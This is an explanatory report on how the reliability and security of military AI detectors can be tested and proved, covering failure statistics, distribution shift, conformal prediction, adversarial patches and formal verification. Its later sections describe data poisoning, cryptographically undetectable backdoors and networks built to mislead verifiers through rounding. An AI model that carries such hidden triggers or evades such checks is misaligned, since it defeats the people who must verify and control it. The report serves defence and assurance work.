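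A good track record is one possible justification. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a company's method has worked *k* times out of *k*, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. All eight products must have been shown to meet the same high standard, and they must resemble the new one. Few makers of military AI could show this. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. In a scenario with 43 deaths, the 2019 recalculation required 10 to 20 times more miles than less cautious methods to support its claim.

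Accelerated testing is the most promising of the three for a detector. Butler and Finelli accept that it can work for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. On their figures, software that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 16 days of testing, even for the one-in-a-billion target. They doubt it would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and warn that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

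A tester can also concentrate on the hard cases. Suppose that 1% of launchers are under camouflage netting and that the detector never fails on the others. To show that it misses fewer than 1 launcher in 10,000 overall, the tester only has to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those under netting, which takes 299 tests. This reduces the number of tests a hundredfold, but the result depends on both assumptions. If the enemy puts netting on half its launchers, the same tests show only that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 200 overall. And if the detector also fails on launchers covered in mud, these tests will not reveal it. Salako and Muhammad make a similar point about self-driving cars, where methods for finding rare dangers usually depend on a validated model of how often those dangers occur.

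### When a new model arrives

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the version of the software that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a detector is a much larger change than a typical repair because it can alter millions of weights at once.

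New versions are often better, as a vendor may point out, but the improvement slows down. Littlewood and Strigini give failure data for a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total time on test rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The program became less than four times as reliable, while total testing grew nearly twelvefold. Improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain take longer and longer to find.

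The Department of War made delivery within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. That criterion applies to the general-purpose models that AI companies release to everyone, but testers would also have only about a month to test each version of a detector that is updated monthly. If a test range can stage 100 independent passes over launchers a day, it can complete 3,000 in a month. If the detector misses none, the tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days, and by then the tested version would be about ten updates old.

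Tests on stored images are much faster, since a computer can run a new version on the whole collection in hours. The Pentagon would have to keep those images hidden from the vendor and replace them regularly. Otherwise the vendor could, deliberately or not, tune each version to do well on them, and the score would become a less and less reliable measure of performance on other launchers.

It can also compare versions directly. If the old and new detectors agree on an image, the new one cannot be worse on it, so people only need to check the images on which the two differ. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical work on carrying evidence over from one version of a car's software to the next, which requires good grounds for thinking that the change was an improvement. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a system on a small scale and expands its use as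 evidence of safe operation accumulates. For the detector, this could mean a month in which analysts see its flags but no weapon acts on them. That would meet a 30-day deployment deadline without treating the new version as proven.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing many of the old barriers but argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose. If nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They acknowledge that fluent answers with exact coordinates can also make operators trust a model too much. Either way, the department would gain less from a new model than its release date suggests.

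### Who can check a vendor's figures

The armed services run their own operational trials, in which troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees those trials and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said that the office had been doing redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services can still test, but fewer people outside them will examine the results, and a service that has fought for a weapon's budget has reason to hope the weapon does well.

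The Pentagon has been looking for tools that would let a smaller staff test more. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit sought an evaluation system that would work with any contractor's model and give no vendor a built-in advantage, Peck reported for Military Times. The system would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, simulate failing networks, and attack the models automatically. It would also define what counts as a good score, so that vendors could not pick a flattering measure.

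In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered standard test methods, which were due for review by 3 October 2026, with the director of the National Security Agency acting for the secretary of defense. Parts of them may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the president made assurance a pillar of the policy without naming an office to carry it out or directing funds to it. Their objection holds for the daily work of testing, but it is too broad when applied to the methods, because the memorandum does say who must write them. The agreements of May 2026 raised the number of companies that can supply advanced models to the most secret networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry see no matching growth in the staff and equipment for evaluation.

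The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents. Six respondents had identified risks in using their system in operations. Seven said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

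Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force, in one answer, said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester can still count such a model's errors, but cannot check whether the vendor trained it on the test images. If so, the model may have memorised the answers.

Ten projects out of at least 378 are too few to represent the department, as the GAO warned. Alissa Czyz, the audit's director, told Eisner that some were also at an early stage. The respondents answered between June and August 2025, so the January 2026 strategy cannot have caused the gaps. The shortage of staff is better documented. The division that supports responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation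 to address this but had not acted on it by 22 October.

Companies may end up filling the gap. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes industry leaders taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. Contracts could limit this conflict of interest by giving the Pentagon the right to run its own tests. But in an earlier report, the GAO found that the department was not set up to collect lessons from past AI contracts, including which testing terms had worked.

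### Trials of autonomous boats and drones

News reports from 2025 give some idea of what independent testing can reveal. In August, Reuters described a Navy trial off California in which an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, and L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

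In November the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats had shut down in the water during a Navy exercise in May, and that sailors had warned afterwards of a risk to life. The boats were running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that is meant to let one person direct many autonomous machines. The newspaper also reported that a test of Anduril's Anvil interceptor drone had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using its Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the incidents did not reveal fundamental flaws.

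Neither report gives a failure rate that the companies had promised, so the trials cannot show that anyone broke a guarantee. They do show that a simple count of failures can mislead. If one software fault stopped all the boats, the exercise produced one failure of the shared software, not a dozen separate ones. That is worse for a commander, because a shared fault makes losing every boat at once far more likely. If twelve boats each fail independently 10% of the time, the chance of losing all twelve is one in a trillion. If a single fault can stop them all, that chance may be as high as 10%.

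Anduril has a point about development, since engineers run early trials to find faults. But if it discounts those failures when judging the finished product because the software has changed, it must also discount the old software's successful runs. To estimate a failure rate for the version on offer, the Navy would need a record of every run with that version, including the uneventful ones that newspapers don't report.

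## Whether test results hold in the field and against an enemy

Suppose the launcher detector has found 299 launchers in a row over open desert, and the Pentagon then sends it to a country of pine forests and snow. The result still holds for the desert, but we can't tell from it alone how well the detector will work in the forest. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Here, the "distribution" is which kinds of images occur and how often.

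Testers can apply a result from one set of data to another only if they know how the two differ. The easiest difference to adjust for is a change in proportions. If the system detects 99% of launchers by day and 50% by night, as in the earlier example, a unit that does half its flying at night can expect to find about 75% of them (0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50%). This works because testers have measured both rates, and it assumes that nights in the war zone look like nights at the test range.

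If a detector has not been tested in some of the conditions it will face, its overall miss rate can only be given as a range. Suppose that 90% of launchers are in desert, where tests show that the detector misses 1%, and the other 10% are in snow, where nobody has tested it. The overall miss rate is 0.9% if the detector finds every launcher in the snow and 10.9% if it finds none. Testing it on a few dozen launchers in snow would narrow that range, but another million desert images would not. In wartime, the share of launchers in snow is also a guess.

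### Target recognition in the field, 2017 to 2024

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental program to recognise missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, although its own scores implied 90%, according to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data and found the false confidence more worrying than the errors. An operator who would recheck a result with a low score may accept one scored at 90%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial does not show which of them caused the errors.

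Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had similar trouble. Lawfare recounts that special operations troops in Somalia, who received its first algorithms, found the software useless and disconnected it. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent repeated Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, Maven about 60%, and Maven in snow 30%. The software has changed since. It also draws on more data sources, which creates more chances for shift, because a failure rate measured on one camera does not automatically hold for another. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and that the number has since risen significantly, according to industry sources.

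### Whether newer models do better

Vision models have improved much since 2021, so the old trials prove little about a detector on sale today. The best recent evidence comes from radar images, because researchers have controlled what changes between training and test. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a data set of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. It reports that methods with good results on older data performed poorly on new angles and scenes.

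Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used this data set to find out why. Shaya trained a modern network to name the vehicle type in images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Shaya also trained two other networks, one on images with the vehicle blanked out and one on images with everything else blanked out. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

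| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the training scenes, a network could identify a vehicle's type three times out of four from the surrounding ground alone. The ground was no help in other scenes, where a network that had relied on it did worse than one trained without seeing the background. A vendor who tested only in the training scenes could truthfully report 97% accuracy.

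Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looked down, while holding the amount of training data constant. At the angles used in training, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A larger model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did not help either, and scored 16.8% in the new scenes.

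When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network mostly misidentified the unfamiliar vehicles as types it had been trained on from that angle. Adding images for only some types therefore lowered accuracy on the rest, which matters when an enemy fields a new weapon. A launcher detector might lose less accuracy, because separating launchers from other vehicles is easier than choosing among 40 types, but it would need a test in the new conditions to show that.

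Tests with ordinary cameras gave similar results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway, some of it snowy. The footage is private, so no developer could have trained on it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a launcher from a lorry. The best model approached 30% average precision, a score that reaches 100% only if a detector finds every object, raises no false alarms and draws its boxes in the right place. Extra training on civilian drone images improved results on footage shot from the air but worsened them on footage shot from the ground.

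Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. However, they did not train a detector on the military footage for comparison, so their study shows that the public models did poorly but doesn't measure how much better a specialised one would do. Battlefield video links also constantly alter images in routine ways, such as through file compression and changes in brightness and contrast. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that they were generally not robust even to such routine changes.

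Developers can reduce the loss by adding images that resemble the new conditions. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, generated artificial aerial images to help detectors work in new regions. Detection scores were 4 to 23% higher than with training on the original region alone. The team, which included the Army Research Laboratory, needed only rough labels for the new region. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) applies a similar idea to camouflage by painting artificial patterns onto pictures of 15 classes of military vehicle. Both methods prepare a detector only for conditions its engineers have thought of.

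### Conformal prediction

The program in Simpson's trial produced a number that looked like a probability but was not one. Conformal prediction turns such numbers into a statement backed by a mathematical proof. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the method works with any model.

Suppose a version of the detector divides a total score of 1 among several vehicle types. Engineers take a calibration set of 1,000 labelled images that were not used in training. For each image, they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the score the detector gave the correct type. If the detector gave "launcher" 0.62 for a picture of a launcher, the error score is 0.38. For an error target of 5%, they multiply 1,001 by 0.95 and round the result, 950.95, up to 951. The threshold is the 951st smallest error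 score.

If that score is 0.70, the software from then on lists every type to which the model gives at least 0.30. An image with 0.55 for "launcher", 0.35 for "lorry" and 0.10 for "tank" gets the list "launcher or lorry". The method guarantees that such lists contain the correct type at least 95% of the time.

The proof assumes that a new image comes from the same source as the 1,000. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in one of the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This holds even for a poor model, which reaches 95% by producing long lists, since a list of every vehicle type is always right. A buyer should therefore also ask for a limit on the length of the lists.

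Coverage is the share of lists that contain the right answer, and the 95% is an average over both calibration sets and vehicles. A particular detector calibrated on 1,000 images will usually have a true coverage between about 93.5% and 96.5%. Coverage can also differ between vehicle types. Suppose it is 97% on common vehicles and 57% on a rare type, perhaps the enemy's newest launcher. If the rare type makes up 5% of cases, the overall figure is still 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%.

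Engineers can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each type. About 50 of the 1,000 images would show the rare type, and its threshold would be the 49th smallest of those 50 scores. With fewer than 19 images of a type, the vendor can keep the 95% guarantee only by putting that type on every list. The vendor also has to know which groups need their own threshold, so it cannot set one for a launcher that intelligence has not yet discovered.

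### How shift voids the guarantee

The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose engineers calibrated the detector in the desert and now fly it over snow, where the model gives 40% of launchers a score below 0.30. The lists for those launchers leave out the right answer, so coverage on launchers is 60%, though the lists may look as short as before. In Simpson's trial, conformal prediction could have corrected the false confidence only if someone had calibrated the program on images taken from nearly overhead.

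If engineers know how the proportions have changed, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration images. For example, if night scenes make up a tenth of the calibration images but half of the images in use, each night image should count nine times as much as a day image. But weighting cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains no snow scenes. Engineers can then guarantee only a lower level of coverage. If 90% of the images in use still come from the calibrated conditions, coverage cannot fall below 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, even if the lists for all the other images are wrong.

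Software can also detect signs of shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such monitors for drones, including how long they take to detect a change. With the same ranking argument, a vendor can guarantee that a monitor raises a false alarm on at most 1% of familiar images, because the vendor has familiar images to calibrate it on. There is no such guarantee for the share of unfamiliar images that will set off the alarm, which depends on what those images are. An alarm is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that conditions are still the same.

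### Inputs that an opponent chooses

Unlike snow, an enemy will deliberately try to defeat the detector. An opponent can create an adversarial input by altering what a model receives to make it fail, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described a sticker that could make a model miss a tank or label it a school bus.

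A measured failure rate offers little protection against an enemy because it applies to images drawn at random. A detector might fail on only one image in a million, but an enemy who finds that image can present it every time.

Some defences come with a proof, and randomized smoothing is the best known for large image models. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the model answers "launcher" on a share *p* of the noisy copies. The smoothed answer then cannot change under any alteration of the image smaller than

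*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius *R* is about 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new copies look like the old ones. In the worst case, an alteration of size 0.5 would cut the share of "launcher" answers from 99% to about 91%. At size 1.16, the share could fall to 50% and the majority answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from *p* alone.

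The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so an alteration of size 1.16, spread evenly, changes each number by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale that cameras usually use to record brightness, and a person would not notice it.

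Netting is far outside this limit. If it covers a tenth of the image and changes each number there by 50 steps, the alteration has a size of about 24, roughly 20 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover a 50-step change to only 11 of the 50,176 pixels. To certify the whole netting at the same *p*, the engineers would need noise about ten times as strong as the difference between black and white, which would hide the picture. No certificate against small changes covers a decoy such as an inflatable launcher, because it really does look like a launcher.

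The certificate also ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, so a detector that mistakes a lorry for a launcher can be certified to keep making that mistake. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. In 2019 the best smoothed models correctly classified 37% of images in a standard set of everyday photographs with a certificate of radius 1.0, and 12% with a certificate of radius 3.0. Later methods have raised such figures, but the changes netting makes to an image are still too large for the certificate to cover. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the software has to estimate it by running the model hundreds of times or more on each image. A vendor can still promise a certificate of this kind against slight digital tampering between the camera and the model.

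### Patches and paint outdoors

Physical attacks are harder to carry out than digital ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches in a desert, photographed from above, and found them entirely ineffective. It suggested that the real-world threat "may be overstated". *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), however, reported a printed patch that fooled a detector in 540 frames taken with a phone. Two existing defences largely removed its effect. Another defence that had done well on digital images did worse than many others outdoors because it tended to mistake people for patches. The defences were weakest when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on, and the attack was weaker in brighter light.

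The two trials are compatible, because a phone is much closer to the patch than an aircraft is. They suggest that a launcher detector on a high-flying aircraft is less vulnerable to printed patterns than laboratory results imply. They do not suggest the same about ordinary paint and netting, which require no knowledge of the model and have hidden vehicles from human observers for over a century.

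DARPA has paid for research on attack and defence. When it set up its programme on deception, existing defences were "effective only against particular attacks", according to DARPA's *GARD*. The programme's researchers produced a test platform, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of photographs of physical patches. By 2024 DARPA had handed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and Turek called the defences state of the art. The tools let a tester try many known attacks with little effort. Passing such a test is evidence that a system can withstand those attacks, but an opponent may use a different one.

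A later DARPA programme, SABER, is meant to attack ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. DARPA acknowledges in *SABER* that nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Neither vendors nor critics can therefore show how large the risk is. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack sensors, data links and the surroundings. DARPA planned about two years of work, with one round of exercises on ground vehicles and another on drones. The defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of it, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from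 data poisoning* (2026).

Europe is at a similar stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029. Until buyers share such a benchmark, vendors who call their systems "robust" may be referring to different attacks.

### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

An opponent can also interfere before the detector reaches the field, by tampering with the training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong outputs only when a particular trigger appears. A detector with a backdoor might find launchers reliably except when they carry a certain mark. Ordinary test images do not contain the mark, so this detector would pass the test with 299 launchers as easily as one without a backdoor.

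More testing may not reveal tampering by the vendor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest vendor can add a backdoor to any model, and that a buyer who can only run the model will not find it. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any image to get the label they want. Without the key, finding even one image that the honest and tampered models label differently would be as hard as forging a digital signature, the technique that protects software updates. A buyer who tested 3 million images instead of 299 would still not find the backdoor.

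Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result: even a buyer who can inspect the weights and the training data could not tell whether a model has a backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, but not the deep networks in a modern detector. It shows that full access to the weights does not, in principle, guarantee that a buyer can detect a backdoor, but it does not establish that every detector on the market could hide one this well.

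The researchers conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a backdoor. One remedy they consider is for the Pentagon to supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the vendor used them. This would work if the vendor provided only computing power, but it is much harder if the Pentagon also relies on the vendor's expertise to design the training. Further training by the Pentagon may not remove the backdoor, because some backdoors survive it.

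Randomized smoothing offers partial protection because its theorem holds for any model. If the Pentagon adds the noise itself, alterations smaller than *R* cannot change the answer, even if the model has a backdoor. However, a vendor who knows the strength of the noise can build a backdoor that responds only to larger alterations.

Defenders have a better chance against an outsider who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks that work purely through the labels of training examples. Kaneko proves that if a model can learn the trigger from those labels, a defender can learn it too, by repeating the same training on a similar set of examples. The defender needs access to the weights and no more examples than the attacker used. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker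 and stayed hidden from the defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger in action, which a buyer who suspects nothing won't have. The proof also does not cover a vendor who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, spent several years working on how to find backdoors in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results. One method looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Another works backwards from the model to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. It takes more computing and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

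In one contest round that used language models, the four best detection programs perfectly separated tampered models from clean ones. When the evaluators tried them on a small set of models whose backdoors fired less reliably, some did hardly better than guessing. The same change made little difference in an earlier round with smaller models. A high score in such a contest therefore may not carry over to a different kind of backdoor, because distribution shift can affect the detection tool as well as the model it checks.

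Reese and colleagues also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify the cows, much as Shaya's networks relied on the ground around the vehicles. An opponent who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. Removing a known backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Attempts can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that the backdoor is gone.

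The Pentagon therefore has to rely partly on how the vendor handles its data. In its cybersecurity guide for AI, DoD (2025), the Pentagon tells its organisations to protect the integrity of training and input data throughout a system's life. A vendor can commit to this by recording where each image came from and who could change the images or the weights. According to Military Aerospace's *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026), the Army asked industry in March 2026 for ways to identify poisoned data and certify that data sets are complete, and it will accept proposals until March 2031.

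## What can be proved about a trained model

A test shows what a detector does with one image. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and the proof can cover every input in a stated range, including untested ones. Randomized smoothing gives a similar proof for a model with noise added to its inputs, whereas formal verification works on the network's own formula.

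That formula is known in full, even though nobody can find a rule for launchers in it. A neural network, the usual kind of model in such software, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. In a very common design, it then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is therefore a long chain of multiplications, additions and on-off switches.

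A property is a claim that every input in a given range produces an output that meets a given condition. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that programs called verifiers check a property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier finds one, the property is false and engineers can study the case. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for the entire range. It may also stop without an answer, in which case the property may be true or false.

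### A proof with two neurons

The method is easiest to follow on a tiny network, adapted here from one that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use as an example. Its input *x* is how far a drone has drifted from its course in kilometres, negative to the left and positive to the right. One neuron passes on *x* if the drone is to the right, and the other passes on −*x* if it is to the left. The output *y*, the strength of the steering correction, is their sum:

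*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 while the drone is within a kilometre of its course, which means *x* is between −1 and 1. A quick method tracks only the range of each neuron. Each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so the method can conclude only that their sum is between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the limit of 1, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which would require the drone to be on both sides of its course at once.

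The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range. If the engineers had required *y* to stay below 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.8.

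Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons may have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, fixing the states of about a tenth of the neurons often determined the rest. Verifiers can also avoid splitting the problem into cases and track only the range of values each neuron can take. In exact arithmetic, this method never approves a false property, but it leaves many true ones unproved, and the number grows as networks get deeper.

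### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and were exploring replacing it with neural networks that would fit in three megabytes. They trained 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes in the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

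The team wrote ten properties. One is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Two others are that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Some properties applied to a single network and others to dozens, which made 171 combinations of property and network to check. The verifier proved 130 of them, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. Previous certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a dangerous input between the tested ones.

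Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues write that these violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. If so, the mistake was in the specification. But declaring a failed requirement unnecessary is also the easiest way to pass, so a buyer should still ask who judged the violations acceptable.

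Verification suits ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, so a condition such as "near and approaching from the left" translates into a few inequalities about distance and angle. The launcher detector's inputs are the colour values of an image, and it has to be trained because nobody can write inequalities that separate the images with launchers from the rest. Engineers can instead take one labelled image and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the detector's answer. Like a smoothing certificate, such a proof does not cover netting, because netting changes the image too much.

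### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers round numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding in their verifier left its results without a full guarantee. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could exploit rounding errors in a different verifier and in networks that classify small images. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it against small alterations. They then took an altered version that the network almost misclassified and added tiny random changes until rounding error made the network misclassify it, even though the verifier had certified that the network would classify it correctly. This did not overturn any of the ACAS Xu results, though Jia and Rinard mention that the ACAS Xu verifier had occasionally given incorrect results on other large problems.

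A more careful verifier does not remove the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while the customer runs one that rounds them. The order of addition, which made language models give different answers to the same prompt, can therefore also make the customer's network violate a property that was proved for the ideal one.

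Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour appears only with a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A dishonest vendor could therefore hide a backdoor from a proof as well as from a test. One remedy they mention is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, so engineers can put a firm limit on the rounding error. Without such a remedy, a vendor's proof should at least specify the chip and software version on which the network will run, and account for how they round.

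### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July round. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters (mostly weights) | What a proof establishes | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
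|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice or scores meet a written rule | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Answer survives a change of one brightness step per pixel | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Predictors of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays within limits or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | Answer survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 100 |
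| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Answer survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. Three of them solved every ACAS Xu problem within a time limit of about two minutes each, whereas the original attempt used days of computing on a single property. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems involving the aerospace company Collins's predictors of part life. For small networks with physical inputs, a vendor can now reasonably offer proofs as part of a product.

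A model's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but each of its 18 proofs covers only pixel changes around one photograph. Transformers, the design behind language models, were harder to verify even at about a two-thousandth of that size. The transformer sample somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because its designers had removed the problems that a simple method could solve. A rival program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the sample, but the organisers rejected ten of its answers to other problems.

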